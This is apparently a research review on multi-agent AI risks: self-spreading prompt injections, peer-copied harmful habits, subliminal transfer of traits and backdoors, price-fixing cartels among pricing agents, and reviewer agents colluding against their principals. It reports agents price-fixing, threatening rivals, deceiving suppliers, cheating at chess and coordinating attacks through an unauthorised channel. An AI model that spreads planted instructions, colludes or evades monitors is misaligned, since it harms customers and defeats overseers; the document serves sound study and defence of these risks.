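Instructions and goals have spread between agents in experiments, though how far they spread depends heavily on the model and the setup. An instruction or goal changes what an agent tries to do, which may include recruiting other agents, whereas a false claim changes what the agent believes.

An outsider can plant an instruction in something an agent reads. For example, a web page about a payment service could contain an order to leak customer data and pass the order on to other agents. Agents can also pick up a habit or goal from their peers, as when one coding agent skips the tests to finish sooner and another copies it. Finally, a model can acquire a trait from data that never mentions it, such as lists of numbers that another model wrote. A filter that searches messages for harmful orders might catch the planted instruction, but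 it could easily miss the habit and would find nothing in the numbers.

### Planted instructions

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it can mistake one for the other. In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call this failure "instruction boundary collapse" and treat it as the main cause of indirect prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in a document, email or web page.

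Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, studied injected instructions that also make each agent copy them to the next. They attacked chains of GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 agents through emails, PDFs and web pages. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, an ordinary injection rarely got past the second agent, while a self-copying one went further. Self-copying attacks still succeeded about 20% less often than when agents shared the full history, because the attack stopped spreading if any one agent failed to copy the instruction.

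Attacks failed more often against GPT-3.5 than against GPT-4o, partly because GPT-3.5 was less able to carry them out. Lee and Tiwari found that GPT-4o ignored the attack in 66% of failed cases, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5, which more often made errors or did nothing. A more capable model may therefore be better at recognising an attack but more dangerous once it has accepted one.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town where GPT-4o agents talked in random pairs. One agent carrying the instruction spread it through a population of 10 in about 5 turns and a population of 50 in about 11. But when the agents' memory system ranked the instruction as unimportant, they stopped recalling it and it died out within a few turns.

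### When an outbreak dies out

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) described this race between spreading and forgetting with an equation. They simulated up to a million agents based on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads images as well as text. In each round the agents paired up at random, and one agent in each pair took an image from its memory and asked the other a question about it. The researchers placed one harmful image in one agent's memory. After 27 to 31 rounds, nearly every agent carried the image and behaved harmfully.

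Let c be the share of agents that carry the image, β the chance that a carrier passes it to a partner who lacks it, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. Only the agent that asks the question can pass the image on. A group of N agents has N/2 conversations per round, and in a fraction c(1 − c) of them the asker carries the image and the answerer doesn't. The share of carriers therefore changes at the rate

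dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

where the first term counts new carriers and the second counts recoveries. As in the earlier network model, the share grows from a small start only if spreading outpaces recovery, which here means that β/2 is greater than γ. If β ≤ 2γ, the outbreak dies out no matter how many agents carried the image at first. If β > 2γ, the share settles where the two terms cancel, at 1 − 2γ/β.

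If β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. If agents lost the image four times as fast, with γ at 0.4, the outbreak would die out. A large population gives little protection. With the original values and one initial carrier, the image reaches half the agents after about 24 rounds in a group of 1,000 and about 47 in a group of a million.

Carriers don't always misbehave, so a monitor that counts harmful acts can underestimate how many agents are carriers. If each carrier behaves harmfully in only 20% of rounds, the monitor would see an average of 15% of agents misbehaving per round in the example, where 75% are carriers.

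The equation implies that a defence can either make agents harder to infect or help them recover faster. In the simulation, agents recovered when newer images pushed the harmful one out of their fixed-length memory, so longer memories slowed recovery. Gu and colleagues left open how to build a practical defence. Their agents all used the same model, which made it easier for one image to work on all of them.

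### Planted instructions in newer models

The models in both 2024 studies are now several generations old. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested newer models, with agents that never talked to each other directly. Each simulated person had a personal assistant with a private memory, and people exchanged reports and other files. An assistant could read a harmful instruction in one file, store it in memory and later reproduce it in a file for someone else. In the larger simulations, the instruction reached 60 to 80% of assistants based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, through chains of up to eight hops.

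The main attack required assistants to contact an outside service the attacker ran, so strict limits on outgoing connections would block it. The assistants would then have to pass the whole instruction along themselves, and it would degrade each time one summarized or paraphrased it. The researchers also tuned the attack to each model, so their figures show what a determined attacker might achieve, not how often such attacks happen.

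Files and messages also pass between organisations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an infection can start with another organisation's agent and arrive by a route that the receiving organisation can't see or control.

### Habits and goals from peers

An agent that almost never comes up with a harmful shortcut itself may still follow one that appears to be already under way. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 20 scenarios with four model setups. On normal tasks, agents carried out a prohibited action 0 to 5% of the time. When they resumed a task from a record in which the prohibited plan had already been started, the rate was 40 to 95%. This was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers directly requested the same harmful result.

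The records came from a model that the researchers had modified to behave badly, and the agents received them as earlier steps of their own task. A message from another agent might be less persuasive. The experiment also tested only one handover, so it doesn't show that the behaviour would continue along a chain of agents.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tracked how ideas spread through whole groups of agents. They instructed one of six coding agents to promote a belief, such as the importance of whale welfare or the supremacy of AI, and allowed it only to send messages. They counted another agent as converted if its memory file contained clear advocacy of the belief at the end of the run. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents began writing software to translate whale calls.

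Harmful beliefs generally spread less than benign ones. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B adopted the belief in AI supremacy, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not. Beliefs also spread much less when the agent that first held the belief could reach the group only through one other agent.

In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and kept only their files between meetings. Agents often restated a belief in their own words, so its content could fade while the request to pass it on survived. The researchers also tested requests to take a specific action, such as creating a file with an advertisement. Agents carrying such a request passed it on in 55% of meetings if they had stored it in the file that supplied their standing instructions, but in only 17% if they had stored it elsewhere. At these rates, each carrier would need to meet about two new agents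 in the first case, or six in the second, for the request to keep spreading.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found this kind of spread easy to mitigate. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions made it almost completely immune, even to messages the researchers had tried to adapt to the warning. Some warned agents persuaded the carrier to delete the idea. Giving agents a task also reduced the spread, mainly because busy carriers forgot to pass the idea on. On a simulated social network, the researchers couldn't produce an idea that spread through posts alone. They also found no very successful cases on Moltbook, a real social network for agents, despite several attempts by others.

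Capability alone didn't protect a model. In the paired meetings, GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune.

Anderson suggests that these results may also be some evidence that realistic spread is hard to simulate. Researchers would need to test ideas that actually arise and spread in real groups of agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues used a language model to generate the ideas they tested, and they accept that naturally arising ideas might spread even though these did not.

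This objection matters most for the warning, because an agent watching for self-spreading ideas may not recognise one in another agent's tip for finishing a task faster. In the July 2026 incident, for example, an OpenAI agent cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue an attack. The experiments show that a warning can stop an open campaign to convert agents, but they are weaker evidence that it would stop a bad habit from spreading.

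### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from data unrelated to that trait, an effect they named subliminal learning. They start with a teacher, a model with a trait such as a preference for owls. The teacher generates unrelated data, for instance by continuing lists of numbers, and the researchers filter out anything obviously linked to the trait. They then train a student, a copy of the model the teacher was made from, on this data and ask it to name its favourite animal.

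Training on numbers might change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to the teacher's trait. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) therefore counts a trait as transferred only if it is stronger in the student than in both the original model and a control copy trained on data from a teacher without the trait.

The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in *Beyond Owls*, where they trained a Qwen teacher to count letters and then had it answer unrelated questions. A Qwen student trained on those answers became much better at counting letters. A Nemotron student did not improve, scoring 9.8% before training and 9.5% after, although training it directly on the task raised its score to 80.9%. A likely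 explanation is that the trait leaves faint statistical patterns in the teacher's output, and only a model with nearly the same internal structure responds to them as the teacher would.

The table shows the main results of Dubiński and colleagues for students that shared their teacher's base model.

| Behaviour | Comparison | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters correctly | 27.3% (original model) | 59.8% | 95.2% |
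| Answers in French if the prompt contains a female name | 0.0% (prompts with male names) | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Tries to cheat at chess | 10.9% (original model) | 58.3% | Nearly 100% |

The French rule is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The student learned it from lists of numbers that contained no names or French. The chess student also trained only on numbers, yet it learned to tamper with games against a chess program it couldn't beat fairly.

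Dubiński and colleagues present these results as proof that such transfer is possible, not as an estimate of how often it happens. For French and chess, the students learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next piece of text, which carry more information than the text alone. When a student saw only the text, learning the French rule took 50 times as much data, and the rate peaked at 17.0%. Simple preferences also transfer unreliably. *Subliminal Steering* found meaningful transfer in only one of four models when a prompt gave the teacher its trait.

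Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) needed much less data in *Subliminal Corruption*, where a model became sycophantic after training on about 250 lists of numbers. But they used GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and scored its answers with an automatic measure of text similarity, so the threshold may not apply to current models.

Subliminal learning requires training, so it doesn't occur just because two agents talk. It can happen between agents when a developer trains new ones on text that older ones wrote. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) looked for a related effect in conversation. They told the first of six agents, all based on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, to favour a number that this model associates with a particular animal, and to share its enthusiasm for the number. The agents then passed messages down a chain. The researchers discarded the few runs in which a message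 named the animal.

When the numbers were associated with lions, the first agent named lions 427 times as often as the model normally did, and the last agent named them 3.1 times as often. Part of this increase came from discussing any numbers at all. The associated numbers had about 20 times the effect of randomly chosen numbers on the first agent and twice the effect on the last. The difference was still statistically significant at the last agent for only three of the ten animals.

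The effect on truthfulness was small. Weckbecker and colleagues tested a chain of three agents on common misconceptions, comparing numbers associated with false answers to numbers associated with true ones. Average accuracy differed by only 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points between the two types of number. Accuracy was between 70.8% and 74.2% with both types, down from 78.7% without the conversation, so talking about numbers lowered accuracy more than the hidden associations did.

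A monitor could see agents praising a number but not know what the model associates with it. Anderson therefore considers this kind of spread much harder to filter than openly stated ideas. But each model has its own associations, so a group with several different models should be less vulnerable.

### Spread between agents or a shared cause?

Many agents can start to misbehave at the same time even if none has influenced another. They may all have read the same web page or file, and agents that share a model are likely to react to it in the same way. Anderson warns that one harmful feature in the code repository used by all of an AI laboratory's agents could affect every agent that reads it.

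The agents' logs can help show whether a behaviour spread between agents or came from a file. If it spread between agents, each new case should follow contact with an earlier one. If a file caused it, agents should change after they read the file, whether or not they had contact with an agent that already showed the behaviour. Similar wording is weak evidence that it spread, because copies of one model often make the same choices independently.

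Investigators could get stronger evidence from an experiment in which they give fresh agents the suspect file and let only half of them exchange messages. Suppose 30% of the connected agents misbehave. If about 30% of the isolated agents do too, the file alone can explain the behaviour. If only 2% of them do, the messages matter. Both can also contribute, for instance when one agent writes the harmful file and the others read it, so investigators should check who edited the file.

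Researchers also need to verify that the isolated agents really are isolated. Wu and colleagues put random markers in one of two supposedly separate test environments and read them from the other. This proves that a route existed, but it doesn't show that any agent had used it. For the same reason, Wu and colleagues don't assume that OpenAI's agents found their shared message board through a hidden channel, since common inputs or independent discovery could also explain it.

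The right defence depends on whether a compromise spreads between agents or reaches them all from a shared source. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a large, randomly connected group in which agents have an average of k links and each link transmits a compromise with probability q. If kq is greater than 1, one case can grow into an outbreak that reaches a share S of the agents, where S = 1 − e^(−kqS). With k = 4 and q = 0.5, S is about 80%. Splitting the agents into four isolated groups of equal size would limit an outbreak from one case to about 20% of all agents. The split would not help if all four groups read the same harmful file.

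Using several different models may help in both situations, because text that misleads one model may not mislead another. Anderson recommends that monitors run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from another family. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents could read the same file and be misled too.

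## When do agents that set prices collude?

Agents that set prices can sustain collusion when each earns more over time by keeping its price high than by undercutting the others once. Economists can state this condition exactly, which makes pricing the best-understood case of collusion. In simulated markets, AI agents have kept prices high both by agreeing on them in messages and by watching each other's prices.

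### When undercutting pays

In the Bertrand pricing game, several sellers offer the same product and pay the same cost for it. In each round, they all set their prices at the same time, and customers buy from the cheapest seller. Sellers tied for the lowest price share the customers equally.

If sellers set prices only once, competition pushes the price down to about cost. Suppose three sellers buy a product for $10 and all charge $14. Any of them could charge $13.99 and win every customer. They would have the same incentive to undercut each other at $13 or $12, so none of these prices is stable.

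Repeating the game gives the other sellers a chance to respond. Let M be the total profit per round when all n sellers charge the high price, so that each earns M/n. Let d be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value now of a dollar of profit in the next round. If d is 0.9, that dollar is worth 90 cents now. The discount factor can also represent the chance that the game continues for another round.

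A seller that always keeps to the high price earns a stream of profits worth

M/n + d·M/n + d²·M/n + … = M/(n(1 − d))

A seller that charges slightly less takes almost all of M, but only once. Suppose the others respond by selling at cost forever, so that nobody earns anything afterwards. Keeping the high price is then at least as good as undercutting if

M/(n(1 − d)) ≥ M

which simplifies to d ≥ 1 − 1/n. Three sellers can therefore sustain a cartel if d is at least 0.67, and eight sellers if d is at least 0.875.

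For example, let M be $120 and d be 0.8. If three sellers share the market, each earns $40 per round, so undercutting brings in three rounds' profit at once. Sharing is worth $200 to each of them, which is more than the $120 from undercutting. If there are eight sellers, each earns $15 per round, so undercutting brings in eight rounds' profit at once, while sharing is worth only $75.

A cartel can last when the condition is met, but it may not form. Selling at cost in every round is also stable, so the sellers still need a way to reach the high price together. A known last round is another obstacle. Nobody can punish a price cut in that round, so every seller has a reason to make one. The sellers then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

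### Punishment and visible prices

Punishment doesn't have to last forever. If the sellers return to the high price after k rounds, an undercutter gains M − M/n now and loses M/n in each of the next k rounds. The cartel holds if

d + d² + … + dᵏ ≥ n − 1

With d at 0.9, three sellers need three rounds of punishment and eight sellers need 15.

Sellers can punish a price cut only if they know about it. If they notice it one round late, the undercutter takes all of M for two rounds, and the condition becomes d² ≥ 1 − 1/n. The table shows the effect of this delay.

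| Sellers | Lowest d if rivals notice a cut at once | Lowest d if they notice one round late | Rounds of punishment needed at d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 0.94 | 15 |

A public price list helps customers compare sellers, but it also helps a cartel catch members that cheat. Sellers can even use it to coordinate without sending each other messages. One seller raises its price, waits to see whether the others follow, and lowers it again if they don't. Coordinating this way without an agreement is called tacit collusion.

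Some high prices may not depend on threats. Language Log's *More on algorithmic culture* quotes a theoretical result in which two pricing strategies form a Nash equilibrium at close to the monopoly price, although neither contains an explicit threat. A regulator who looked only for retaliation would miss such sellers.

### From learning algorithms to language models

Calvano and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simple pricing programs can learn by trial and error to punish price cuts. The programs used Q-learning, in which a program tries different actions and keeps updating its estimate of the long-term reward from each. They could see past prices but couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to collude. They still settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival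 cut too, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

Two sellers captured about 85% of the extra profit that a monopolist would earn, three captured 64%, and four captured 56%. The programs usually needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice against each other, which few real markets could offer.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that pricing agents based on language models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level in markets with few sellers, without practice or any instruction to collude. The results extended to auctions. Small changes to the instructions had a large effect on prices. For instance, agents charged less when their instructions included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

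Fish and colleagues also investigated why prices were high. According to a summary in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), the agents charged more after their competitors had, and they changed their own prices slowly. Their written reasoning mentioned the danger of a price war. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so the researchers inserted this worry into the agents' reasoning. Prices rose significantly, which suggests that fear of a price war was one of the causes.

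The number of sellers also affects collusion among language models. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient agents, meaning agents that put a high value on future profit, settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level. The figure was 36% for three agents, 11% for four and 3% for five. The formula above predicts that larger groups need more patience to collude, but the threshold rises only from 0.67 for three sellers to 0.80 for five. The larger groups also took longer to settle on a price, so a good part of their difficulty was probably in finding a common price, which the formula assumes sellers have already done.

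### Anthropic's pricing game

Sellers that can talk to each other can agree on a common price instead of searching for one. In a Bertrand game that Anthropic ran in 2026, three to eight agents bought a product at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent told the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

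Anthropic then removed every direct channel of communication. The agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public price board, which Anthropic also counts as collusion.

The evidence for the second case is weaker. Sellers in a competitive market also end up with equal prices, because a seller that charges more loses its customers. Equal prices suggest collusion only if they stay well above cost, and Anthropic doesn't report how high the prices were. With an agreed price floor, collusion doesn't have to be inferred from prices, because the agents wrote down what they were doing.

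A forum post, *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, describes a similar result with a different set-up. Three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded for eight rounds with an optional chat channel. All the models tested used the channel to negotiate and enforce price floors.

### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

The company Andon Labs runs a longer, messier simulation. In Vending-Bench, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, manages its stock and sets prices, and its score is the money it holds at the end. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can write to each other. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so the market resembles the Bertrand game.

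Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel there in early 2026. The news site Futurism reported that the price of bottled water rose to $3, and the model then wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" According to the website Claude World, Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and an older Claude model.

Its successor, Opus 4.8, still fixed prices, but less often, as Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) shows. In one run it considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed price coordination, agreed to a competitor's plan and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It called this coordination "tacit", although it had arranged the plan by message. It also threatened agents that broke an agreement, which corresponds to the punishment in the formula. For example, it warned one agent that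 in a price war that agent would run out of money first.

The year ends on a fixed date. Opus 4.8 apparently knew this, since it kept notes with titles such as "endgame plan". By the backward argument above, no cartel should have formed, but the agents evidently didn't reason that way, or didn't expect their competitors to.

One agent behaved as the one-round game predicts. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report about a run in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol competed against Opus 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. All three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, then charged $2.14 once the others had agreed. If customers would buy 300 bottles in total, three sellers splitting the sales equally at $2.15 would each make a profit of $65, while a seller that made every sale at $2.14 would make $192.

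Later results vary widely between models, even models from one developer:

- Fable 5, also from Anthropic, was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. It formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. In one instance it also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies, so that it could dictate that competitor's prices.
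- Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) contrasts this with Opus 5.5, which considered collusion about 30 times, rejected it each time and never took part.
- GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, which competed against Opus 5.5 in four games, did not collude either. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four.

All three models in those four games still deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5, for example, told a new supplier that the previous supplier had charged about 20% less than it really had. So a model that refuses to fix prices may still cheat in other ways.

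### Did business training produce the cartels?

Anthropic has partly explained this behaviour. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, a document on the model's abilities and safety, reports that the previous model, Opus 4.7, had been trained in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and dropped it for Opus 4.8.

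The change made Opus 4.8 worse at business. It fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals than Opus 4.7. With reasoning effort set to high, it ended the year with $5,787, compared with $7,971 for Opus 4.7. At the maximum setting, it made $2,992, compared with $10,937. Anthropic is now working on training that improves business skills without the misconduct.

This training can explain only part of the price-fixing. The system card mentions dishonesty but not cartels, and Opus 4.8 fixed prices without the training. The card also states that Andon Labs found no clear instances of the concerning behaviour seen in earlier models, but Andon Labs reported price-fixing on the same day. The two statements may refer to different games, because the card discusses Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a business with no competitors to collude with.

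Whether a model colludes also seems to depend partly on what it believes about its situation. Andon Labs notes that Opus 4.8 often knew it was in a simulation, and that when it declined to collude, it seemed to do so to avoid a penalty. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. A model that refuses because it expects punishment might collude where it expects none. It is also possible that a model colludes in a simulation because it thinks the game permits it, but might refuse in a real market.

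### Collusion, or similar models making similar choices?

Anthropic presents its pricing game as an example of what happens when agents behave alike. Copies of one model often make the same choice independently, so several copies could all choose a high price without the threat of retaliation influencing them. This is a reason to doubt that high prices show collusion when agents only saw each other's prices, but much less so when they agreed on a price floor in writing.

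Similarity between agents doesn't always favour high prices. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does than if both do. The agents could communicate, and they all settled on the same strategy. They then betrayed each other at the same moment, which lowered everyone's reward.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If agents keep prices high because they expect retaliation, prices should fall when they can't see what their competitors charge. If they merely think alike, hiding the prices should change little. Anthropic could test this by running its game again without the public board. Mixing different models should also break up a pattern that depends on the agents thinking alike. Agents that expect retaliation could still collude with a different model if each can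 interpret the other's price changes.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested markets that mix different models. Four sellers set prices for 200 rounds without communicating, in a version of the Bertrand game where a lower price attracts more customers but not all of them. Lee used the cheapest models from four developers and ran every market 20 times. Some markets had four copies of one model, some had two copies each of two models, and one had all four models.

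The results for identical sellers suggest that similarity doesn't fully explain collusion, because profits depended on which model the sellers used. Markets of four Claude or four Gemini agents captured 72 to 79% of the extra profit a monopolist would earn, while DeepSeek markets captured 24%. GPT markets captured none, although their prices drifted above the monopoly level, where sellers lose more from departing customers than they gain from the higher price.

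Mixing models didn't reliably restore competition. Gemini's starting price and the price it settled on were both the highest, and markets with Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models. Claude started lower and followed its competitors down, which made markets with Claude less collusive. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

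In mixed markets, the more a model pulled prices up, the smaller its share of the extra profit. DeepSeek captured the largest share, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT, which had pulled prices up the most. Lee attributes this to price leadership, in which one seller raises its price and the others follow but stay slightly cheaper. A company whose agent leads prices upwards could therefore harm its customers and still earn less than its competitors.

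*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that differences between agents weaken collusion. Prices fell when some agents were less patient than others, and collusion collapsed when a language model competed against a Q-learning program. The program couldn't interpret the model's attempts to establish a cooperative price, and the resulting instability drove both towards competitive prices.

These findings are compatible if collusion depends on sellers understanding each other's prices. Models from different developers have probably all learned from similar texts about business, so any of them may treat a price rise as an invitation to collude. A Q-learning program has no such background and learns only from the rewards it receives. The evidence favours real coordination over mere resemblance, but it doesn't rule out a shared cause, because language models from four companies are still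 much more alike than the human managers of four randomly chosen companies.

### Agreement and parallel pricing in law

Competition law in the United States and the European Union depends on whether sellers coordinated, and high prices alone don't prove that they did. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between companies and also "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of competing, without a formal agreement. *Agentic AI*, an article by the law firm Linklaters, explains that purely parallel conduct is not itself unlawful, though authorities have long found it hard to separate from illegal signalling between competitors.

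Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a company is liable for what its pricing algorithm does, just as it is for an employee who works under its direction. In the United States, the Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that landlords shared confidential data through its rent-setting software and so avoided competing. A settlement the department proposed in November 2025 would restrict the use of competitors' recent non-public data to set rents.

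If agents working for real companies agreed on price floors through a private channel, as in Anthropic's game, their messages would give authorities written evidence of what looks like ordinary price-fixing. Agents that only read a public price list leave no such record, even if customers pay just as much. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* points out that authorities can't verify how human executives arrive at their prices either, so they judge companies by their conduct. Whether two agents exchanged messages about prices may therefore matter more to a court than whether they reasoned about retaliation or simply thought alike.

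## When do agents work together against the people they serve?

Two agents have a reason to work together against their principal when both gain by hiding something and neither expects the other to reveal it. Cartels usually don't fit this description, because they harm customers while the sellers' own principals profit. Among agents that all work for one company, a reviewer approving poor work is a more likely case, since companies often use one AI agent to check another. Economists had already studied the same problem with human inspectors.

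### The principal, the supervisor and the worker

Tirole (1986), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, analysed organisations with three levels. A worker produces something for a principal, who can't see how well the worker does. A supervisor sees more and reports to the principal. In an example from Tirole's 1985 working paper, a worker makes parts, an engineer checks a sample for faults, and the principal sees only that the parts arrive.

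If side deals are impossible, the principal can pay the engineer a fixed wage, whatever the report, and cut the worker's pay when the engineer finds faults. The engineer then has no reason to lie, but also no reason to turn down a favour from the worker. Tirole calls such favours hidden transfers and expects most of them to be non-monetary. Once they are possible in this example, the engineer's reports become worthless and the principal is better off not hiring one.

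Paying the engineer to report faults can change this. Suppose a batch is faulty. The worker earns $100 if it passes and $70 if the engineer reports the faults. The engineer earns $50 plus any reward for reporting. The table compares an honest report with a deal in which the worker pays the engineer to stay silent.

| Reward for reporting | Worker and engineer after an honest report | Hidden payment | Worker and engineer after a deal |
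|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $70, $50 | $10 | $90, $60 |
| $20 | $70, $70 | $25 | $75, $75 |
| $40 | $70, $90 | $30 | $70, $80 |

Both gain from the deal if there is no reward or the reward is $20, but with a $40 reward the worker would have to pay more than the $30 that silence is worth.

More generally, let L be the worker's loss from a report, R the engineer's reward, and k the value to the engineer of each dollar the worker spends on a favour. The worker will spend at most L, which is worth kL to the engineer, so the reward prevents the deal if R > kL. When L is $30, the reward must exceed $30 if the worker pays cash (k = 1), but only $15 if the engineer values the favour at half what the worker spends on it (k = 0.5).

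Random inspections reduce the reward needed to prevent the deal. Suppose the principal inspects a batch directly with probability p. If the inspection exposes a cover-up, the worker loses L and the engineer pays a fine F. The condition becomes R > k(1 − p)L − pF. With cash payments, a 20% chance of inspection and a $50 fine, any reward above $14 is enough.

A large reward can tempt the engineer to invent faults, so it should depend on evidence the engineer can't forge. The principal could instead cut the worker's penalty, which makes the engineer's silence less valuable to the worker but also gives the worker less reason to make good parts. Tirole concludes that the threat of such deals limits how strongly an organisation can reward performance. Long relationships make the problem worse because they help people keep to secret bargains. Tirole sees this as one reason to hire outside consultants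 and to move civil servants between posts.

### When AI agents check other AI agents

Training and instructions, rather than wages, can give an AI reviewer something to gain or lose. If a company tells both the coder and the reviewer to finish the payment page by Friday, reporting a fault makes the reviewer miss its own target. R in the formula is then negative, and the reviewer may approve bad code without any favour from the coder. A developer could instead train the reviewer by rewarding it for reporting faults that later tests confirm. Starting a new reviewer without memories for each job would make it harder for the two agents to exchange favours over time.

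The reviewer may be a copy of the agent it checks. Suppose it values the coder's success as much as its own. A report that earns the reviewer $20 but costs the coder $30 then looks like a net loss of $10, so the reviewer stays silent even though nobody has paid it to. Blocking private messages would not help, because the two agents never made a deal.

Some agents do report misconduct without a reward. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on mathematical proofs and cheating spread among them. One agent filed bug reports demanding disqualifications and stopped proving theorems in protest, while another exposed the cheating on the public message board. But nobody was actively monitoring the feedback channel, so the agents who objected had little chance of stopping the others. One of them suspected that the exercise was an alignment test,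 so it might not have objected in ordinary work.

### Can a large, diverse group prevent collusion?

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people can get reliable answers from highly capable AI systems without trusting any one of them. Some systems propose answers, others look for errors, and the design of the group makes collusion fail. Drexler restates the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) and lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder.

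| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|
| Few systems need to take part | Many systems need to take part |
| It works even if some refuse | A single refusal ruins it |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | Their histories differ and some goals conflict |
| Any two systems can communicate | Information moves only through a few limited channels |
| They decide repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each makes a single decision and sees little |
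| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack this shared knowledge |

Drexler adds that developers have other reasons to choose most of the conditions on the right. For example, a varied set of critics catches more honest mistakes as well as more lies.

Having many critics helps much less if they are copies of one model, because they would tend to stay silent about the same plans, just as they tend to accept the same false claims. Discussing the recent incidents, Anderson suggests that misalignment arising from an agent's situation may appear in many copies at once.

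Copies may also coordinate without talking, as Anthropic's agents did when many of them chose the same name for a code branch. Similarly, a critic might stay silent because it expects its copies to stay silent, and they might do so because they expect the same of it. Limiting communication would not prevent this kind of coordination. Isolation can also fail in practice. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated the July 2026 attack through an unauthorised message board.

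A broader objection is that systems much more capable than people would find ways to cooperate that their designers hadn't foreseen, because they would all gain more from that than from exposing one another. Drexler's conditions don't rule this out, but the objection assumes that the systems can predict each other well and that they all gain from the same outcome. A critic whose only goal is to find errors gains from exposing the others. The dispute depends largely on whether developers can reliably give critics such goals, and on how much the systems can infer about each other from limited information. Two systems debating each other are a harder case for Drexler than a large group, since only two need to agree.

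Drexler's argument is also about systems that answer questions and receive controlled information, whereas many current agents work on long tasks, keep memories, share files and run on the same model. Those features belong in the left-hand column. Even if collusion is avoidable, as Drexler argues, it could still occur in groups of agents that developers build for convenience.

King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) reports the researchers' argument that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible and that people should instead rely on diverse AI systems to balance and correct one another. This makes collusion a more pressing concern, because the balance fails if the systems side with each other.

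### Measuring collusion in a cooperative task

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure collusion among agents that are supposed to cooperate. It expresses each task as a distributed constraint optimisation problem, in which every agent controls some of the choices, each choice has a limited set of options, and all the agents should maximise one joint score F. F is the sum of smaller scores, each of which depends on some of the choices.

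In one of the three environments, agents act as software engineers and divide up a list of tasks. Each agent can claim at most one task. The joint score rises with the number and priority of the claimed tasks, and falls with their cost and with duplicate claims. In the other two environments, agents schedule meetings or manage hospital patients and supplies.

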